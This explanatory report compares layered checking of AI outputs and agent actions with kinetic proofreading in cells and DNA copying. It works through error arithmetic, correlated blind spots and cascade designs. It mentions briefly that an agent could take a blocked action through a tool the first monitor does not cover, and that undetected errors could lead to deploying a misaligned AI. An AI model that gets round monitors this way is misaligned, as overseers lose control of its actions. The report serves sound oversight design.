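# Trading extra computation for lower error rates in layered AI oversight

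## What layered checking is and what it promises

Layered checking means putting an AI system's output through more than one check before anyone relies on it. The output may be an answer to a question, a piece of code, or an action that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) is about to take. Each check takes computation and time, but it may catch an error that the others miss. If the checks fail independently of one another, a few mediocre ones can together catch as many errors as one very good one. Living cells similarly use extra energy to test the same molecule more than once when they copy genes and build proteins. How well this works for AI oversight depends mostly on whether the checks fail independently, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

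The *generator* is the system being checked. A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects the generator's output, such as a second model, a set of rules, a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a person. A *monitor* is a verifier that watches an AI system's actions or outputs for harm. A *gate* is one accept-or-reject step in a pipeline. Researchers have not settled on this vocabulary. *VReAct* (2026), a proposal for building checks into AI agents, notes that work on agents uses "verification" for self-critique, reranking, confidence estimates and formal proof, and it reserves "gate" for fixed program checks such as a compiler or a test runner. This report uses "gate" more broadly because the arithmetic is the same whatever does the checking.

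### Two kinds of error

A gate can accept a wrong or harmful output, or reject a correct one. The *false-accept rate*, α, is the probability that it accepts a wrong or harmful output. The *true-accept rate*, β, is the probability that it accepts a correct one, so the false-reject rate is 1 − β. For a monitor, a false accept is a miss and a false reject is a false alarm. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, describes every verifier by α and β. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), on the cost of running language models as agents, also distinguishes the two errors.

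How far a user can trust the released outputs depends on their *precision*, the share that are correct. Precision depends on the generator as well as the gate, so the two rates are not enough to determine it. In an invented example, a gate accepts 10% of wrong outputs and 95% of correct ones, and it checks 10,000 outputs from each of two generators.

| | Generator wrong 1% of the time | Generator wrong 50% of the time |
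|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs produced | 100 | 5,000 |
| Wrong outputs released | 10 | 500 |
| Correct outputs produced | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Correct outputs released | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| Share of released outputs that are wrong | 0.11% | 9.5% |

The false-accept rate is 10% in both columns, yet the share of bad releases differs by a factor of about ninety. In both cases the gate multiplies the *odds*, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong, by 9.5. The odds rise from 1 to 9.5 with the weak generator and from 99 to about 940 with the strong one. This factor is β divided by α, the gate's *likelihood ratio* (Λ).

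In the first column, the gate blocks 585 outputs, 495 of which are fine. When errors are rare, even a fairly good gate produces mostly false alarms, and a person or another system has to handle them.

When nothing passes, the system can *abstain*, which means it returns no answer or hands the case on. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies how a person can check a model's claims by questioning it, places abstention in the field of selective prediction, where researchers judge a rule by its error rate on the cases it answers. A system can reach high precision by refusing every hard question and still be of little use, so Aksu separately reports coverage, the probability of committing to an answer at all.

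### Why overseers want very low error rates

A false-accept rate of 10% can be too high when the volume of actions is large. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. The gate above would let ten harmful actions through every day. It would also raise about 50,000 alarms a day, nearly all of them false. If one person can read 200 cases a day, the company would need 250 people to review them all.

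Errors are a bigger problem in long tasks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* models a task as a chain of steps, each with a small probability of error, in which an undetected error carries through to the end and is never visible in later outputs. At a 1% error rate per step, a task of 300 steps is free of errors about one time in twenty. The same calculation applies to proteins, which are chains of amino acids. *Many will enter, few will win*, a study of trial-and-error processes in cells, notes that the error rate must stay below 0.2% per amino acid for even half of all 300-unit chains to be free of errors.

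Some failures would be too harmful to allow even once. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers having AI agents do the research meant to keep AI systems safe. It warns that a missed error in that research could lead to the deployment of a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, with possibly catastrophic results. It also argues that a person's approval does not show that the work is correct on research tasks that are hard to supervise. Hiring more reviewers would therefore ease the shortage of readers but might not lower the false-accept rate.

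### The multiplication argument

Suppose two different verifiers each miss 10% of wrong outputs. Of 100 wrong outputs, the first lets 10 through. If the second does as well on those 10 as it does on wrong outputs in general, it stops 9 of them, so the pair misses 1%. A third verifier of the same quality would bring the miss rate to one in a thousand, and six in total would bring it to one in a million.

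The promise of layered checking is that the layers' miss rates multiply together, while each layer only adds to the total computation. Aksu proves a general version, in which the number of gates needed grows only logarithmically as the target error shrinks, so each further tenfold reduction in error takes about the same number of extra gates.

The result depends on that "if", a condition called *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether an output is correct, one gate's verdict gives no further information about another's. Verifiers can meet this condition and still agree most of the time, because good ones accept most correct outputs and reject most wrong ones, but they must not tend to make the same mistakes. The ten outputs that reach the second verifier are an unusual sample, since each has already got past a verifier. If the second verifier is an exact copy of the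 first and gives the same verdicts, all ten pass, and the joint miss rate stays at 10% for twice the computation. Two sets of misses that each cover 10% of the errors can overlap completely, partly or not at all, so the individual miss rates show only that the joint rate is between 0 and 10%.

Verifiers' errors can overlap when they share a *blind spot*, a class of errors that a verifier, or a family of verifiers, accepts almost every time. Fixed program checks have blind spots by construction. *VReAct* observes that such a check passes any output that is wrong in a way its rule does not express, and running it again changes nothing. Models acting as judges have less absolute blind spots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports earlier findings that they favor answers because of their position, their length, or the fact that the judge wrote them, and it warns that good average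 scores can hide systematic failures of this kind. Two judges with the same bias toward long answers will tend to pass the same long wrong answer. How often real AI judges err together has to be measured, and the 1% in the example is a best guess only for someone who has reason to think the errors are unrelated.

### Two ways to chain checks

The multiplication argument applies specifically to the *all-must-accept stack*, a series of gates that releases an output only if every gate accepts it. Miss rates multiply, as above, but false alarms accumulate. If ten gates each independently reject 5% of correct outputs, the stack blocks about 40% of correct outputs.

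The other arrangement is the *escalation cascade*, in which a first check that uses little computation decides which cases go to a second check that uses more. Cases the first check clears get no further review. Aksu describes escalation as a form of abstention, where the first stage passes hard cases to something stronger instead of deciding them. In the simplest version, the system blocks an action only when both checks flag it, which produces fewer false alarms but more misses than either check alone. Suppose two conditionally independent monitors, each with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, review 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

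| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Actions the second check examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10 | 495 | 0 |
| All-must-accept stack | 1 | 965 | 9,415 |
| Escalation cascade | 19 | 25 | 585 |

The cascade misses more harmful actions than a single check does. The first check misses ten, which are never examined again, and the second wrongly clears nine of the 90 harmful actions that reach it. An operator can reduce these misses by making the first check flag more actions. If it misses only 1% of harmful actions but flags 20% of harmless ones, the cascade's total misses fall from 19 to about 11, and the second check has to examine some 2,080 actions. But a cascade of this kind can never miss fewer harmful actions than the second check would miss if it examined every action. Its advantage is that the second check, which takes more resources and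 may well be a person, examines only a fraction of the actions, and few harmless actions end up blocked.

An outsider learns little from the statement "we use several layers of review." Two systems built from identical monitors can differ nearly twentyfold in how much they miss, depending on whether the second layer checks everything the first passed or only what the first flagged.

### Unreliable machines and accurate cells

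The problem of building reliable systems from unreliable parts is older than AI. John von Neumann (1952) took it up in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He asked whether parts that each fail with a fixed probability can form a machine whose error probability stays within a chosen limit. Because a single part delivers the final result, the machine cannot be more reliable than that part. Von Neumann got around this by carrying every message on a bundle of lines, counting it as a "yes" or a "no" only when nearly all the lines agreed, and inserting stages that pulled a drifting bundle back toward agreement. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in 2.7% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines in fewer than one in a billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes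 would need every line multiplied about 14,000 times to run for eight hours between errors, which von Neumann called impractical for the technology of the day.

Two features of those lectures carry over to AI oversight. First, the parts must be reliable enough to begin with. When von Neumann ran three copies of a machine and took the majority result, repeatedly, errors came under control only if a single part failed less than about one time in six. Above that rate, the output became no better than a coin toss. Second, the calculation assumes that parts fail independently. Von Neumann acknowledged that this was a simplification, called dependent failures "a good deal more realistic", and built random shuffles of the lines into the design so that errors would not stay correlated. The analogy with gates is imperfect because a gate can only refuse, while von Neumann's parts outvote an error and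 pass the corrected signal along. Aksu treats voting and gating within one theory and presents both as answers to von Neumann's question.

Von Neumann also believed that a proper theory of error would be a branch of thermodynamics. Two decades later, biochemists described how cells could use energy to reduce errors. An enzyme's ability to tell two similar molecules apart is ordinarily limited by the small difference in how well they bind. Yet protein synthesis makes only about one error in 10,000, and DNA copying about one in a billion, according to *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network*. John Hopfield, in *Kinetic Proofreading* (1974), and Jacques Ninio, working separately in 1975, proposed that the cell uses energy to push the molecule through a step that is hard to reverse, and then applies the same test again. The multiplication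 argument applies here too, since using a test with error fraction *f* twice can bring errors down to as little as *f* squared, according to *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle* (Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues, 1976).

No study published by December 2026 appears to apply the theory of proofreading in full to AI oversight, so the comparison draws on biochemistry, the theory of fault-tolerant machines, and recent experiments with AI verifiers. The nearest AI counterpart is Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), in which several copies of a model vote on each output and the generator tries again if too few approve. They prove that, under a condition on which outputs the checkers favor, the failure rate falls exponentially as computation increases. The analogy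 with cells is weakest at this condition. A wrong molecule passes the first test because of random thermal motion, so its chance of passing the second is independent of the first result. But a wrong answer may pass a verifier because the verifier cannot detect the error, in which case an identical verifier will pass it too.

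## How cells check the same molecule twice

Ribosomes build a cell's proteins. A ribosome reads a strand of messenger RNA three letters at a time and adds one amino acid to the growing protein for each three-letter word, or codon. Transfer RNAs (tRNAs) deliver the amino acids. Each tRNA carries an amino acid at one end and has three letters of its own at the other, and the right tRNA is the one whose letters pair with the codon. A wrong tRNA may differ by a single letter and still pair, but less firmly. In the simplest models, right and wrong tRNAs differ only in how firmly they pair.

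*Kinetic proofreading*, the mechanism that Hopfield and Ninio proposed, gives the ribosome two chances to lose a wrong tRNA. *Many will enter, few will win* sets out Hopfield's version as a sequence of steps:

1. Binding: a tRNA drifts into the ribosome's empty site and pairs with the codon.
2. First chance of release: the tRNA may fall off again, and a wrong one tends to fall off sooner.
3. Driven step: if the tRNA is still there, the complex splits a molecule of GTP, a chemical fuel, and moves into a high-energy state. This step gives off so much energy that it almost never runs backward.
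4. Second chance of release: the tRNA may fall off from the high-energy state too, and again a wrong one tends to go sooner. It then has to start over from step 1.
5. Incorporation: if the tRNA stays on, its amino acid joins the protein for good.

Real ribosomes go through more stages, and wrong tRNAs also move forward more slowly, but this simplified version shows where the accuracy comes from.

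### The limit on a single check

Suppose that right and wrong tRNAs are equally common and bind equally often. A right tRNA falls off at some rate *k*, and a wrong one falls off faster, at *k* times e^Δ, where Δ is the difference in binding energy. Δ is measured in thermal units, each roughly the energy of one random molecular jolt. The rate depends exponentially on Δ because jolts strong enough to break a bond become exponentially rarer as the bond gets stronger.

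The driven step happens at a rate *h* that is the same for both. A right tRNA therefore gets that far with probability *h*/(*k* + *h*), and a wrong one with probability *h*/(*k*e^Δ + *h*). Dividing the second by the first gives the number of wrong tRNAs that pass for each right one:

(*k* + *h*) / (*k*e^Δ + *h*)

If *h* is much smaller than *k*, most tRNAs have time to fall off before the driven step, and the ratio approaches e^(−Δ), the best value of the *discrimination factor*, *f*. If *h* is large, the ratio approaches 1, because nearly everything that binds goes through before the difference in binding can matter. An accurate check therefore has to be slow. *Thermodynamic constraints on kinetic proofreading in biosynthetic pathways* (Ehrenberg and Blomberg, 1980) gives the same kind of bound for any pathway without error correction, where the ratio of right to wrong products stays below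 the exponential of the largest energy difference along the pathway.

Wrong tRNAs usually outnumber right ones. If there are *g* wrong tRNAs for each right one, the error ratio after one check is *g* times *f*. *Kinetic Proofreading*, a textbook chapter with the same title as Hopfield's paper, applies this to the ribosome. With about 20 wrong tRNAs for each right one, an error rate of one in 10,000 requires an energy difference of about 12 thermal units. A mispaired codon may lack only one hydrogen bond, which contributes about 2 units. With that difference, a single check would let through 2.7 wrong amino acids for every right one.

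*Many will enter, few will win* uses more favorable figures. It counts only the wrong tRNAs that pair nearly well enough to get through, about four for each right one, and it estimates the energy difference at the first check as 4 units. That still gives about seven errors for every 100 right amino acids, hundreds of times more than the ribosome makes.

### What a second check adds, and why it needs fuel

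The same reasoning applies to the high-energy state, where the tRNA either falls off or joins the protein. If joining is slow enough, the second check multiplies the error ratio by its own factor of e^(−Δ). When the energy difference is the same at both checks, the error ratio falls to *g* times *f*².

The excess *g* enters only once, because the first check has already thinned out the population that reaches the second. In terms of gates, the odds that a molecule is correct start at 1 to *g*, and each check multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 1/*f*. A large *g* has the same effect as a generator that is usually wrong. For the ribosome, *Many will enter, few will win* puts the second energy difference at about 8 units, which gives a floor of about one error in 40,000. The estimated error rate is roughly ten times higher, possibly because the ribosome would otherwise be too slow and use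 too much fuel.

The second check needs energy because, without it, the system settles into equilibrium, where the ratio of wrong to right molecules in any state depends only on the energies of that state and not on how the molecules got there. A second state with the same energy difference as the first then holds wrong and right tRNAs in the ratio *g* times *f*, however many stages come before it.

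Reactions at equilibrium run in both directions, so a tRNA can fall off the high-energy state but can also enter it directly through the same exit, skipping the first check. In the reversible model in *Many will enter, few will win*, nearly all tRNAs enter this way when the fuel supply is off, so only the second energy difference affects the error rate. With energy differences of 4 and 8 units, a system without fuel makes at least about 13 errors per 10,000. Fuel can lower that minimum about 55-fold.

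Fuel helps by making most tRNAs enter through the first check. Too much fuel makes the driven step so fast that tRNAs move forward before they can fall off, and the first check stops working. The driven step does not have to distinguish right tRNAs from wrong ones. Hopfield's original *Kinetic Proofreading* paper describes the reaction as "strongly but nonspecifically driven". According to Ehrenberg and Blomberg, the pathway needs a branch through which molecules can leave and an energy source that drives them out along it.

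The comparison with AI holds only in part here. A program can ensure that the second gate receives only what the first has passed, without a special supply of energy. The computation goes into running the verifiers. The back entrance does have a counterpart in AI, because an agent may be able to take a blocked action through another tool that the first monitor does not cover. In that case, the stack is only as good as the gates on that other route.

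### A worked example

*Pareto optimal fronts of kinetic proofreading* (Chiuchiu, Mondal and Pigolotti, 2022) extends Hopfield's scheme to any number of checks, counting the initial binding as the first. It uses binding energies of 6.5 thermal units for a right pair of DNA bases and 5.21 for a wrong one, both averages from calculations of how the bases bond. The difference is only 1.29 units, so *f* is about 0.275. If right and wrong bases are equally common, the smallest possible share of errors after *N* checks is *f*^*N* / (1 + *f*^*N*). The table also shows the results when wrong bases are four times as common, and when the wrong base is a perfect mimic with the same binding energy as the right one.

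| Number of checks | Share wrong, equal numbers | Share wrong, four wrong per right | Share wrong, perfect mimic in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 52% | 50% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 23% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 7.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57% | 2.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.63% | 50% |

Five weak checks reduce the error rate from more than one in five to about one in 600. Offsetting a fourfold excess of wrong bases takes about one extra check, since each check improves the odds by a factor of about 3.6. Reaching one error in a billion with this energy difference alone would take about 16 checks. All these figures are limits that the process approaches only as it slows toward a standstill.

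### Fresh noise and perfect mimics

Cells can use the same weak test twice because its mistakes are due to chance. A wrong tRNA passes the first check if no jolt strong enough to dislodge it happens to come before the driven step. Surviving that check does not make it bind any better, and the jolts it meets in the high-energy state are independent of the earlier ones. Its energy disadvantage remains. Each check therefore measures the same signal with new noise, so the two passes are conditionally independent.

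Unlike the ten survivors in the multiplication argument, wrong tRNAs of a given kind that get past the first check are an ordinary sample, chemically identical to the ones that fell off.

This stops being true when the wrong molecules are of several kinds. Imagine that 99% of them have a discrimination factor of 0.01 and the other 1% are perfect mimics. One check lets through about 2% of the wrong molecules. Someone who had measured only this overall rate would expect two checks to let through 0.04%, but they let through just over 1%, and further checks barely lower that figure. The first check removes nearly all the molecules that checking can remove, and just over half of what remains is mimics.

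Spending more fuel doesn't help a cell reject a mimic that binds with the same energy as the correct molecule. In the ribosome model, a second check with no energy difference discards right and wrong tRNAs at the same rate and wastes the GTP. Asking an AI judge the same question again can help, but it can correct only the mistakes that came from randomness in how the model generates text.

### Counting fuel in a test tube

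Chemists can test the theory by measuring how much fuel an enzyme uses for each product. An enzyme that does not proofread should use one unit per product, whether the product is right or wrong. An enzyme that does proofread should use slightly more than one unit for a right product and many for a wrong one, because most wrong molecules leave after the enzyme has used the fuel.

Hopfield and colleagues tested this in 1976 on an earlier stage of protein synthesis, in which an enzyme loads an amino acid onto its tRNA. They used the enzyme that loads isoleucine in the bacterium *E. coli*, and compared isoleucine with valine, which is smaller by one carbon group. ATP supplied the energy.

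The same enzyme also strips amino acids off tRNAs that it has finished loading, and valine comes off much faster than isoleucine. Reloading the stripped tRNAs would have used up ATP and spoiled the count, so the team added a protein called Tu, which binds to loaded tRNAs and shields them. With Tu and plenty of ATP, about 20% of the tRNA carried valine after half an hour, whereas the team could detect no tRNA carrying valine without Tu.

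The researchers counted the ATP used per tRNA at a low ATP concentration, where the background signal was smaller. Isoleucine loading was nearly complete within a minute and used about 1.5 ATP molecules per tRNA. Valine loading reached only 1% in half an hour, while the enzyme steadily split 270 ATP molecules for each tRNA it loaded. The ratio was the same at every time they sampled.

The late check thus accepts 1/1.5, or 67%, of the correct molecules and 1/270, or 0.37%, of the wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 180. Earlier measurements had shown that the first stage favors isoleucine by a factor of about 100. Together the two stages would allow roughly one error in 18,000 if the two amino acids were equally common.

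These numbers fit the *f*² formula well, since the second factor is close to the first. But the experiment measured fuel use, which does not show which physical property the second stage tests. In *Editing Mechanisms in Protein Synthesis*, Fersht (1977) argued that Hopfield's mechanism was wrong for this enzyme because it requires a short-lived intermediate, valine attached to a fragment of ATP, to drift away from the enzyme and then fall apart in solution. Fersht found that the intermediate left the enzyme at a rate of only 0.04 per second and, once free, had a half-life of three minutes. Yet it disappeared within seconds when he added tRNA, so the enzyme had to be destroying it directly.

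Fersht also confirmed that valine binds about 109 times more weakly than isoleucine, and he pointed out that the 1976 ATP counts fit his account as well as Hopfield's. The dispute undermined the idea that this enzyme simply lets the same molecule fall off twice, but not *kinetic proofreading* in the broad sense of a second, fuel-consuming chance to discard a molecule. *Kinetic Proofreading at Single Molecular Level* notes that researchers have since found Hopfield's original formulation inadequate in several other processes too.

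A later measurement of ATP use supports the broad version. *Naturally Occurring Isoleucyl-tRNA Synthetase without tRNA-dependent Pre-transfer Editing* reports that one natural variant of the enzyme, with its site for stripping loaded tRNAs disabled, used 1.1 ATP per valine loaded, almost exactly what an enzyme without proofreading should use. But low ATP use does not always mean that there is no proofreading, because Hopfield (1980), in *The energy relay*, described a proofreading scheme that would show none of the usual signs.

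### A proofreader built from DNA

Kinetic proofreading is hard to isolate in enzymes because they are so complicated. *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* describes a 2024 experiment that instead used short strands of DNA, designed to carry out the proofreading cycle by pairing up and displacing one another. The team believed this was the first kinetic proofreading system engineered from scratch.

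A template strand stood in for the ribosome and joined an input strand to a partner strand. One input matched the template perfectly, and two others each had a single wrong base in the short stretch where pairing begins. Each input started with a blocker strand attached, which the template had to displace, and this step was the first opportunity to reject a mismatched input. Once on the template, the input could either join its partner or meet a proofreader strand, which pulled it off and turned it into waste. A large supply of proofreader strands was the fuel.

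The team ran each input separately and measured the product after three days. Without the proofreader, the template joined all three inputs about equally well, with the right input giving 0.87 and 0.92 times as much product as the two wrong ones. With the best proofreader, these ratios rose to 3.00 and 4.20, and a second design reached 2.71 and 3.91. A third failed, probably because it removed strands too slowly to compete with the joining reaction. The two successful proofreaders also suppressed the wrong products when all three inputs were in the same tube.

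To test whether proofreading needs fuel, the team ran a control that replaced the proofreader with a large excess of ordinary blocker strands, which can also push an input off the template. Wrong products still formed eventually. A blocker that pushes an input off only reverses the first step, so it adds no new discrimination, as the equilibrium argument predicts.

The team then used a similar network to detect single-letter mutations. Without proofreading, the target sequence produced about 1 to 1.7 times as much signal as each of six mutants. With proofreading, it produced about 3 to 7 times as much.

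These gains are modest compared with the enzyme's factor of 180, and the team reported that the best proofreader appeared to work in a slightly unexpected way. The experiment shows that a fuel-driven second check improves selectivity, but it does not precisely measure *f*². The design also differs from Hopfield's because a rejected strand becomes waste. In Hopfield's scheme, a rejected molecule returns to the pool and can try again, so proofreading slows the buildup of wrong products but never stops it. A pipeline that deletes a rejected AI answer is more like the DNA network, at least until the generator produces the same wrong answer again.

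### Double-sieve editing

The isoleucine enzyme avoids the limits of repeating one test by using two separate sites that select by size in opposite directions. The site that loads amino acids is too small for anything much bigger than isoleucine. Valine is smaller, so it fits, although it binds weakly. The editing site is too small for isoleucine, but valine fits and the site cuts it off. Biochemists call this arrangement a *double sieve*.

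The loading site, which is the first sieve, is poor at keeping out small amino acids, and the editing site, which is the second, cannot remove large ones. But the editing site catches the small ones that the loading site lets through, so fewer errors pass both sieves than if their misses were independent. If half of all wrong amino acids were too large and half too small, and each sieve stopped only its own half, each would miss 50% of the errors. Two independent checks with that miss rate would together miss 25%, while these two would miss none.

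A second site can also use properties other than size. Threonine and valine are almost the same size, but the enzyme that loads valine has an editing site that picks out threonine by its chemical character. Fersht describes how this enzyme loads threonine onto the tRNA and then quickly removes it.

*Negative catalysis by the editing domain of class I aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases* tested the isoleucine enzyme on amino acids that differ from isoleucine much more than valine does. The enzyme's loading site favored isoleucine over each of them by a factor of more than 20,000. But when the researchers disabled the editing site and supplied a wrong amino acid, the enzyme attached it to up to 60% of the tRNA. The normal enzyme attached no detectable amount.

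The high figure is possible because the wrong amino acid had no competition and nothing removed it once it was attached. An accurate first check can still let errors build up if enough wrong material reaches it and no later step removes them. Some cells also have free-standing editing proteins, which *The tRNA identity landscape for aminoacylation and beyond* describes as a third sieve.

### The layers of DNA copying

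DNA copying achieves the lowest error rate of these processes by combining different kinds of checks. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application* puts the error rate from the affinity between bases alone at one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, compared with an actual rate of about one in a billion. Even the rate from affinity alone is far lower than the 22% in the worked example. The copying enzyme, DNA polymerase, has a tightly fitting site that tests the shape of a base pair as well as the strength of its bonds.

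Two later layers account for the rest. If the polymerase adds a wrong base, it can back up one position, cut the base out and add another. After the polymerase has moved on, a separate set of proteins scans for mismatched pairs and replaces the stretch of new DNA around them. The figures below are the usual textbook ones. They are rounded and vary with the organism and the type of mismatch.

| Layer | Errors it lets through | Errors remaining per base copied |
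|---|---|---|
| Selection of the base | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Removal by the polymerase | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10 million |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 billion |

Multiplying the layers like this gives about the right total, but the layers are not fully independent. Selection and removal compete for time on the same enzyme, so a change in the first can change how well the second works. For example, a mutant polymerase from the virus T4 makes fewer errors than the normal one even though its base-cutting activity is no higher. It copies DNA more slowly, which probably leaves more time for cutting, and it discards 10 to 100 times as many bases for each one it keeps.

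Mismatch repair can also become overloaded. In *The extreme mutator effect of Escherichia coli mutD5 results from saturation of mismatch repair by excessive DNA replication errors*, Schaaper and Radman (1989) studied a strain of *E. coli* whose polymerase has lost most of its ability to remove wrong bases. They concluded that the strain mutates at an extreme rate both because the polymerase leaves far more errors behind and because those errors overwhelm the next layer, the mismatch repair proteins.

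Saturation differs from a shared blind spot because the repair proteins can recognize these mismatches and would fix most of them if there were fewer. A layer's miss rate measured under normal conditions may therefore underestimate its miss rate when an earlier layer fails. A team of human reviewers behind an automated monitor has the same weakness if its caseload can suddenly grow a hundredfold.

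## What accuracy costs a cell in time and energy

Cells could build proteins more accurately than they do, but they would build them more slowly and use more fuel. Three quantities describe this tradeoff. *Error* is the share of products that are wrong, or sometimes the ratio of wrong products to right ones, which is nearly the same when errors are rare. *Speed* is how many products the cell finishes per second. *Dissipation* is the energy lost as heat per product, including the fuel used on molecules the cell discards.

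If one design is faster, more accurate and less wasteful than another, choosing between them involves no trade-off. Trade-offs arise only among the designs that no other design beats, which make up the *Pareto front*. Chiuchiu and colleagues define the front as the designs for which one quantity can improve only if another gets worse.

The trade-off between energy, speed and accuracy can differ greatly from one molecular machine to another. *An energy-speed-accuracy relation in complex networks for biological discrimination* (2017) compared the ribosome of *E. coli* with the DNA polymerase of the virus T7. The polymerase worked about 100 times faster, dissipated energy at about a hundredth of the rate, and made errors about a thousandth as often. Each machine still faces its own trade-off, which limits what it can achieve when its reaction rates change.

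### Futile cycles in the ribosome

In a *futile cycle*, a tRNA uses a GTP and then falls off the ribosome before its amino acid joins the protein. *Many will enter, few will win* counts these cycles by adding up the probabilities of every path a tRNA can take. The average number of futile cycles per amino acid is the chance that a tRNA falls off after using its GTP, divided by the chance that its amino acid joins.

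The table applies the paper's formulas to the ribosome figures used earlier (four wrong tRNAs for each right one, and energy differences of 4 and 8 thermal units). It assumes the first check is slow enough to work at its best. The left column shows how fast a right tRNA falls off at the second check, relative to how fast its amino acid joins.

| Falling off relative to joining | Errors per 10,000 right amino acids | Wasted GTP per amino acid |
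|---|---|---|
| 0 (no second check) | 733 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 10.8 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | Unlimited |

The first 0.18 GTP reduces errors about 270-fold. Using roughly one more GTP reduces them about another fivefold, and using ten more after that reduces them by less than half. The real ribosome's error rate is ten times the minimum, close to the third row, and the paper estimates its waste at around 0.1 futile cycles per amino acid. The waste is small because the first check needs no fuel and more than 90% of the tRNAs that pass it are correct.

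Accuracy takes so much time and energy near the minimum because the ribosome throws away more and more right tRNAs. At a relative rate of 0.1, it discards about 0.1 right tRNAs and 0.08 wrong ones for each amino acid it adds. At a rate of 10, it discards ten right ones and fewer than one wrong one. Few wrong tRNAs are left to remove at that point, and the ribosome can remove more of them only by letting all tRNAs, including the right ones, fall off more easily.

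The energy driving each cycle matters as well as the number of cycles. For binding differences of a few hydrogen bonds, the same paper calculates that 10 to 20 thermal units per amino acid are enough to get close to the minimum error, and that getting closer takes steeply more energy. Chiuchiu and colleagues found a similar saturation in their model. Raising the energy per fuel molecule from 12.5 to 25 thermal units greatly improved the trade-offs, but raising it from 25 to 100 made no appreciable difference. Splitting one ATP releases about 25 units, so ordinary cellular fuel already supplies about as much energy as is useful.

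### Adding more checks

Chiuchiu and colleagues found the Pareto front by having a computer search for the best combinations of reaction rates in versions of Hopfield's scheme with different numbers of checks. At a given error rate, designs with more checks could be faster and dissipate less. When error was ignored, the number of checks hardly affected the trade-off between speed and dissipation, because the best designs for those two goals barely proofread. In those designs, extra energy went into speed, and doubling a low level of dissipation made the process about 3.6 times as fast.

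Near the minimum error, the results followed two scaling relations. Let *x* be the amount by which the error exceeds its minimum, as a fraction of that minimum, so that *x* = 0.1 means 10% above it. With *N* checks, counting the initial binding as the first:

- speed is proportional to *x*^*N*
- dissipation is proportional to 1/*x*^(*N* − 1)

With two checks, halving *x* cuts the speed to a quarter and doubles the dissipation. With five checks, it cuts the speed to 1/32 and multiplies the dissipation by 16. As *x* approaches zero, the process slows to a halt and the energy needed for each product grows without limit. These relations are fits to numerical results, not exact laws.

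Adding checks helps because each one lowers the minimum error, even though it also makes the approach to that minimum steeper. In the earlier example with DNA bases, three checks could not bring the error below 2.04%. A cell that needed 2.1% would have to run them within 3% of that minimum, almost at a standstill. Four checks have a minimum of 0.57%, so they can reach 2.1% easily.

The benefit shrinks as the number of checks grows. Yu, Kolomeisky and Igoshin (2022), in *The energy cost and optimal design of networks for biological discrimination*, derived an exact formula for the smallest number of futile cycles at a given error rate. Suppose that wrong molecules fall off 100 times as fast as right ones at every check, and that the target is one error per 100,000 right products. The formula then gives these minimums:

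| Fuel-driven checks after the initial binding | Minimum futile cycles per product |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 0.08 |

If wrong molecules fell off 200 times as fast instead, two fuel-driven checks would need 0.26 futile cycles, which is fewer than three of the weaker checks need. Yu and colleagues suggest that this advantage of better checks over additional ones may explain why long proofreading chains are rare in nature. They also found that in the most efficient arrangement, each fuel-driven check reduces the error by the same factor.

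### Where real systems operate

Yu and colleagues calculated that the T7 polymerase goes through only 4.3% more futile cycles than the minimum for its error rate of about one in 100 million. It could in theory reach one in 10 billion, but it would then waste about one fuel molecule per base, roughly doubling the energy needed to copy DNA.

The ribosome uses much more fuel than its error rate requires. In a model where wrong tRNAs also move forward more slowly, Yu and colleagues found that the ribosome could match its actual accuracy without proofreading, but only by joining amino acids 700 times more slowly. Speeding up the earlier steps instead would not work, because tRNAs already bind about as fast as they can drift into place. The ribosome thus seems to use fuel to stay accurate at high speed.

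Other evidence suggests that speed matters most. *Many will enter, few will win* reports that Banerjee, Kolomeisky and Igoshin analyzed measured reaction rates and found the ribosome running at nearly its best possible speed, with its tenfold excess of errors as the trade-off. *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed* reports that *E. coli* with unusually accurate ribosomes makes proteins and grows more slowly. It also describes a tRNA mutation with the opposite effect, which makes protein synthesis faster but less accurate. *Translation accuracy in E. coli* reports more errors in the proteins the bacterium makes in the largest amounts. The paper attributes this to natural selection for speed, but abundance accounts for only a fifth of the variation in error rates, and the correlation could have other causes.

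The enzyme that loads isoleucine falls between these two cases. Its futile cycles are 2.6 times the minimum, but Yu and colleagues estimate that its total energy use is less than 20% above the best possible. It does nearly all of its proofreading after attaching the amino acid to the tRNA. Reducing the waste further would mean slowing an earlier step.

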